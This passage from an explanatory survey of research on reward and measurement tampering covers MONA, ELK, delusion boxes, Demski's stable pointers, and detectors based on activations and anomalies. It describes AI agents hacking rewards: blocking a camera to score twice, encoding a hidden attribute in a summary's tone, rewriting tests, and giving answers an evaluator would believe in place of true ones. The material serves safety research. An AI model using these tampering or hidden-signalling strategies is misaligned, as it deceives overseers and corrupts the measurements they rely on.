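and the agent prefers the neutral position. The designers never have to list which actions count as tampering.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states and ten candidate goals. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

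The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the person giving the reward sees the true state of the world, so only the signal to the agent can go wrong. The design therefore addresses reward function tampering in which an agent seizes the reward channel, but it doesn't cover cases where the observer is fooled, for example by a plastic apricot.

Some candidate goals also favour delusion directly. The goal of making the sensor give a high reading is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not it has tampered. The agent will avoid this goal only if it starts out believing that the goal is unlikely to be the right one. Cohen and colleagues' argument also depends on whether the agent has such a built-in bias.

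Taylor and colleagues credit Everitt and Hutter's design with easing the problem of specifying how rewards relate to goals. They think the design still leaves unspecified how the agent represents the state of the world and which initial probabilities would lead it to the intended goal as it learns more.

Everitt and colleagues later analysed agents that learn the intended reward function from user feedback over many steps. Under their assumptions, such an agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is often desirable, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

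### Approval of individual actions

An agent rewarded for outcomes can gain by tampering now and collecting the reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that removes this reason to tamper. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is myopic because it adjusts each action using only the reward for that action. An overseer provides the foresight by estimating how useful the action will be later and adding this estimate to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to influence its current state and reward but not any later ones.

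One test of the method uses a game with a camera that the agent can block. On a 4-by-4 grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Blocking the camera is closely related to input tampering, although the camera determines when the episode ends and not how much reward the agent gets.

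Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the released training runs, along with the best result from new runs in which a learned model supplied the approval:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

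Farquhar and colleagues calculated the ideal approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the 99.9% shows what MONA can do with excellent oversight, not whether anyone could provide such oversight for a harder task. In a separate test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped this behavior. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering that it can block the camera.

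The result with learned approval is much weaker evidence. Heath trained these agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Agents trained so briefly may rarely get a box into the hole, which would give them little opportunity to score twice.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. When they based the approval on the decision that a separate, frozen model made from the summary, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

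The loan experiment also shows how much measured reward MONA can give up. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored roughly that. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the summary, but in this case the designers did not want the extra reward.

On other tasks, MONA could reduce performance that the designers do want. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

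MONA does not prevent tampering that takes only one step. If a plastic apricot looks real to the overseer, the overseer will approve of putting it on the plate. The method therefore requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. Even an overseer more intelligent than the agent may find them difficult to judge. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a novel-writing system that could plagiarise and disguise the copying well enough that a human reader would struggle to detect it.

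## Teaching a system which cause of its sense data is the goal

Belief-based reward needs a function that identifies the goal in the agent's world model. A designer might try to teach that function by example, but the system might learn to pursue the wrong thing, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry case, where it pursues the webcam image instead of the strawberry that caused it.

Yudkowsky calls the intended lesson a causal goal concept, and gives five conditions for a toy demonstration that a program has learned one:

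- (a) The program has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
- (d) It has the potential to spoof its own senses or make fake versions of objects.
- (e) It learns a goal about a nearby cause of its sense data, and pursues only the real thing even when it could fool itself.

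Condition (b) stops the demonstration from being too easy, because a program unable to form concepts about pixels could not learn the wrong goal. Condition (d) matches the requirement in Arbital's toy problem that the agent be able to interfere with its sensors.

Arbital suggests starting with environments structured as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. While still passive, the agent would learn which hidden variable is the goal, and it would have to keep pursuing that goal once it starts acting.

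### Distance from a known sandwich

Taylor and colleagues sketch a way to define such a goal for a system that has already learned a detailed world model. The designers need one state, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room. To find it, a person puts a sandwich there while the system observes, and the designers record the world state that the system infers. The system's goal is then to bring about states similar to G.

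Similarity depends on a function φ, which reduces each state to a short list of numbers called features. The utility of a state S falls as its features get further from those of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

Taylor and colleagues propose choosing features that make the system's future observations easy to predict. They consider three states:

- In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room.
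- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the human into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box, which simulates a room with a sandwich in it.

A and B look the same until the system moves the camera. The sandwich in A then still looks like a sandwich, while the one in B is clearly an image printed on paper. Features that predict future observations should therefore separate A from B. (The agenda's sentence about moving the camera swaps the two states by mistake.)

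Suppose there are just two features: whether the view looks right now, and whether it would still look right if the camera moved.

| State | Looks right | Still looks right when the camera moves | Distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, the known sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, a real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, a picture and a rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, a delusion box | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The utility function rates the picture below a real sandwich, but it rates the delusion box as highly as a real one. More camera movements would not help, because the box can produce the right view for each one. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues more generally that no experiment can reveal tampering if the sensors recording the result are also compromised and no action can restore them.

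To deal with the delusion box, Taylor and colleagues suggest taking the past into account. Just before state C, the system has not quite entered the simulation, so it may still be able to leave and see that there is no sandwich. The features of that earlier state should be far from those of A. If C had the same features as A, the features would have to change abruptly in one step. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest "slow" features, which cannot make large jumps.

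In the example, if the state before C has features (0, 0), it is √2, or about 1.41, from G. If the features can move by at most 0.5 per step, C must be at least 0.91 from G, and the delusion box no longer gets the highest utility.

Taylor and colleagues say the approach needs to be formalised and studied. They do not test the repair this way, but applying the same invented numbers to it suggests two problems. The first is that three steps of 0.5 add up to 1.5, which is enough to reach G, so a delusion box could start by showing the room as it really is, then show someone gradually bringing in a sandwich.

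The limit also penalises an agent for putting a real sandwich in the room. An empty room has features (0, 0) too, so adding the sandwich requires the same jump of 1.41. Immediately afterwards, the real sandwich would also be at least 0.91 from G. The repair works only if the features change gradually when a real sandwich arrives and suddenly when the agent moves into a simulation, and slowness alone does not ensure this.

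### When the labels compete with the goal

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares three ways to teach a system a goal such as building a bridge:

- **A classifier on percepts.** The system learns to recognise bridge-building from its observations. It can then satisfy the classifier by playing a video in front of its camera. The designers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.
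- **A classifier on the world model.** The system learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns which states of that model contain a bridge. A new trick should now fail for the right reason, because the model shows that nobody has built a bridge.
- **Human judgement of hypotheses.** The system also gets feedback from people on its candidate definitions of the goal.

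Demski objects to a classifier on the world model because the world includes the people who labelled the examples. The system could conclude that "a bridge" means the particular situations that humans recorded and labelled as bridges during training. This hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. Negative examples cannot rule it out, because the humans would have to label the same example both "a bridge" and "not a bridge" to contradict it.

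The wrong hypothesis may even fit the labels better. In Yudkowsky's version, the person labelling strawberries slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A system that has learned "whatever gets the button pressed" can use the banana peel to explain that label, whereas nothing about strawberries explains it. Cohen and colleagues' agent, which concludes that its reward is whatever number the camera records, faces much the same ambiguity.

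How much this matters depends partly on how strongly the system prefers simple concepts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a system watching the control room could have predicted each mistake. If the system explains the labels by "strawberry" plus a random 1% error rate, it needs about 81 bits to specify which labels are wrong, while the button concept needs none.

If the system halves a concept's initial probability for each extra bit in its description, it will prefer the button concept whenever that concept takes fewer than 81 extra bits to describe. Describing a human from scratch would take far more, but a system whose world model already includes the human may be able to refer to them using far fewer bits. With perfect labels, the button concept loses its 81-bit advantage, and the system prefers whichever concept is simpler.

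One remedy Yudkowsky considers is a conservative system that stays close to the training examples, perhaps by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another is a system that asks people which concept they meant. It would have to ask with words or descriptions, because a real experiment would favour the wrong answer. If the system pressed the button with no strawberry present, it would still get a positive label.

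Designers might also forbid any definition that involves the person or the button. Yudkowsky worries that the system could then learn the forbidden concept in another form, as a property of the strawberry so complicated that it contains an implicit model of the person looking at it. Limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept might prevent this.

Demski's reply is to have people classify imaginary cases. In an imaginary world with a bridge but nobody to label it, "a bridge" and "something humans labelled as a bridge in training" give different answers. This seems to deal with Demski's original objection, but it leaves a similar unwanted hypothesis, "whatever people would call a bridge when they read a description of it", which a misleading description could satisfy.

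The drawback of the method is that the system has to explain its world model in terms people understand, which Demski calls "its own pandora's box". A person might think of a diamond as being in a vault or in a robber's bag, while the system's model has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the same difficulty, attributes it to utility being a function of latent variables. People care about things in their own model of the world, and the system's model may not contain an obvious counterpart.

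Another response is to treat labels as evidence about the goal, not as facts about it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a trustworthy system should predict whether a statement is true, instead of whether someone would say it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns this into a way of representing data, in which "the teacher asserts that this is a strawberry" is an observation and "this is a strawberry" is a separate latent variable that may help explain it. The system could then attribute the mislabelled scarf to a mistake by the teacher, without concluding that the scarf is a strawberry. However, most training data outside mathematics and formal science consists of people's assertions, so the system often has little else from which to infer the truth.

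### Asking a model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches the problem by imagining a system that can already predict the effects of tampering. The system, SmartVault, protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. That sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

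To predict the false image accurately, the model must in some sense represent that the camera no longer shows the real room. If people could get the model to report this, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to make such reports.

The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions, and train it on simple cases where people know the answers. The reporter might become a direct translator, which puts what the model represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two give the same answers throughout training unless people make mistakes. The human simulator then fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes, just as the button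 concept accounts for the mislabelled scarf.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, instead prove two results about why feedback on answers is not enough. Both concern agents that perform optimally on the training objective:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe, even when they are false.
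- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, training may still produce an agent of this kind, provided that the training method has no preference between agents that perform equally well.

For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of programs as working or broken. An agent that learned to recognise working programs would score the same on these as one that learned to predict the engineer's opinion. Their answers would differ only for a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

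The result for a perfect evaluator shows only that there is a risk, and it does not cover methods that favour one kind of internal computation over another. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a possible source of better feedback. They assume in their proofs that the people and the agent already share a set of variables, so the translation problem in the diamond example would be an additional difficulty.

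*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, in the hope that it will extrapolate beyond the best oversight it has experienced. But a model that took "ideal" to mean "the most careful human in training" could do equally well in training, so the ambiguity seems to remain unless something else favours the intended interpretation.

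### Finding faked measurements inside a network

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets built for this purpose at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood's post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* calls the task a special case of ELK, and probably the most important and tractable one.

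One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check whether something in the vault is shiny enough, whether something is hard enough, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and alter the code behind the other two checks.

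The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The detection methods had no labels identifying these programs. Roger and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

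One of the more successful methods used cases where the measurements disagreed. If the vault appears to contain something shiny but nothing hard, someone may have tried to fake the diamond and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations, to recognise such cases, hoping it would also recognise complete fakes. It performed best on a set of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, but was still far from perfect.

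No method did much better than the simple baselines on the dataset closest to everyday practice, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct. Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond programs, though Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close those four came to a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues also created the mismatches between measurements and outcomes themselves, so the experiments do not show how well the methods would detect tampering that a model had learned through training.

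Detection works much better when researchers can label the bad behaviour. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues collected 173,561 coding attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so they used prompts that permitted shortcuts such as rewriting the tests. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the attempts. A shortcut counted even if it failed.

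Their best detector combined the model's activations with simple features of the finished files. On unfamiliar problems, it scored a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also used their detectors to penalise shortcuts during reinforcement learning, much like the warning signal Q in Arbital's proposal. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detectors stayed accurate as the model changed.

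This is a strong result for shortcuts that people already know how to recognise. When the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcut attempts in the evaluation data involved changing them, which leaves visible evidence in the files. The judge could also see how each program performed on hidden tests. But a plastic strawberry that fools every available judge would be mislabelled in such a dataset.

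*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm et al., 2026) reports that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its output. This could give a monitor time to intervene, but the experiments covered only one reward-hacking benchmark.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests checking for departures from normal behaviour to catch tampering that nobody can label. Researchers would find the usual reason the diamond appears safe in cases without tampering, then test whether that reason still applies in a new case. They would not need to have seen that kind of tampering before.

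Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple detectors based on this idea. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as "Bob". The detectors were given easy Alice-type questions and had to pick out the Bob-type ones among harder questions with unfamiliar names. The best average AUROC was 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.936 for Mistral 7B, but no detector worked well across all models and tasks.

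Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only one name of each type. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were using the names. A detector can therefore learn the wrong concept in the same way as the system it monitors. It can appear to recognise faulty reasoning when it has only learned to recognise the name "Bob".

Other methods look for truth inside a model without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 80% accuracy on a task where people reached about 60%. The method failed when the researchers arbitrarily defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, because this was unrelated to the concept of a good poem already in the model. The method seems to find a concept already prominent in the model, which helps only if the designers want that concept.

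Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how elicitation methods perform when another feature is more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a comment in which a character agreed with one chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the methods had to judge the accuracy of political statements, every method except one kind of ensemble produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

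Rare misbehaviour was also difficult to find. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method, which used labels from a separate, easier task, scored above 0.75 AUROC at separating malicious commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers. Nobody has those answers in the cases where such methods would be most useful, so a detector that had learned the wrong concept could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.
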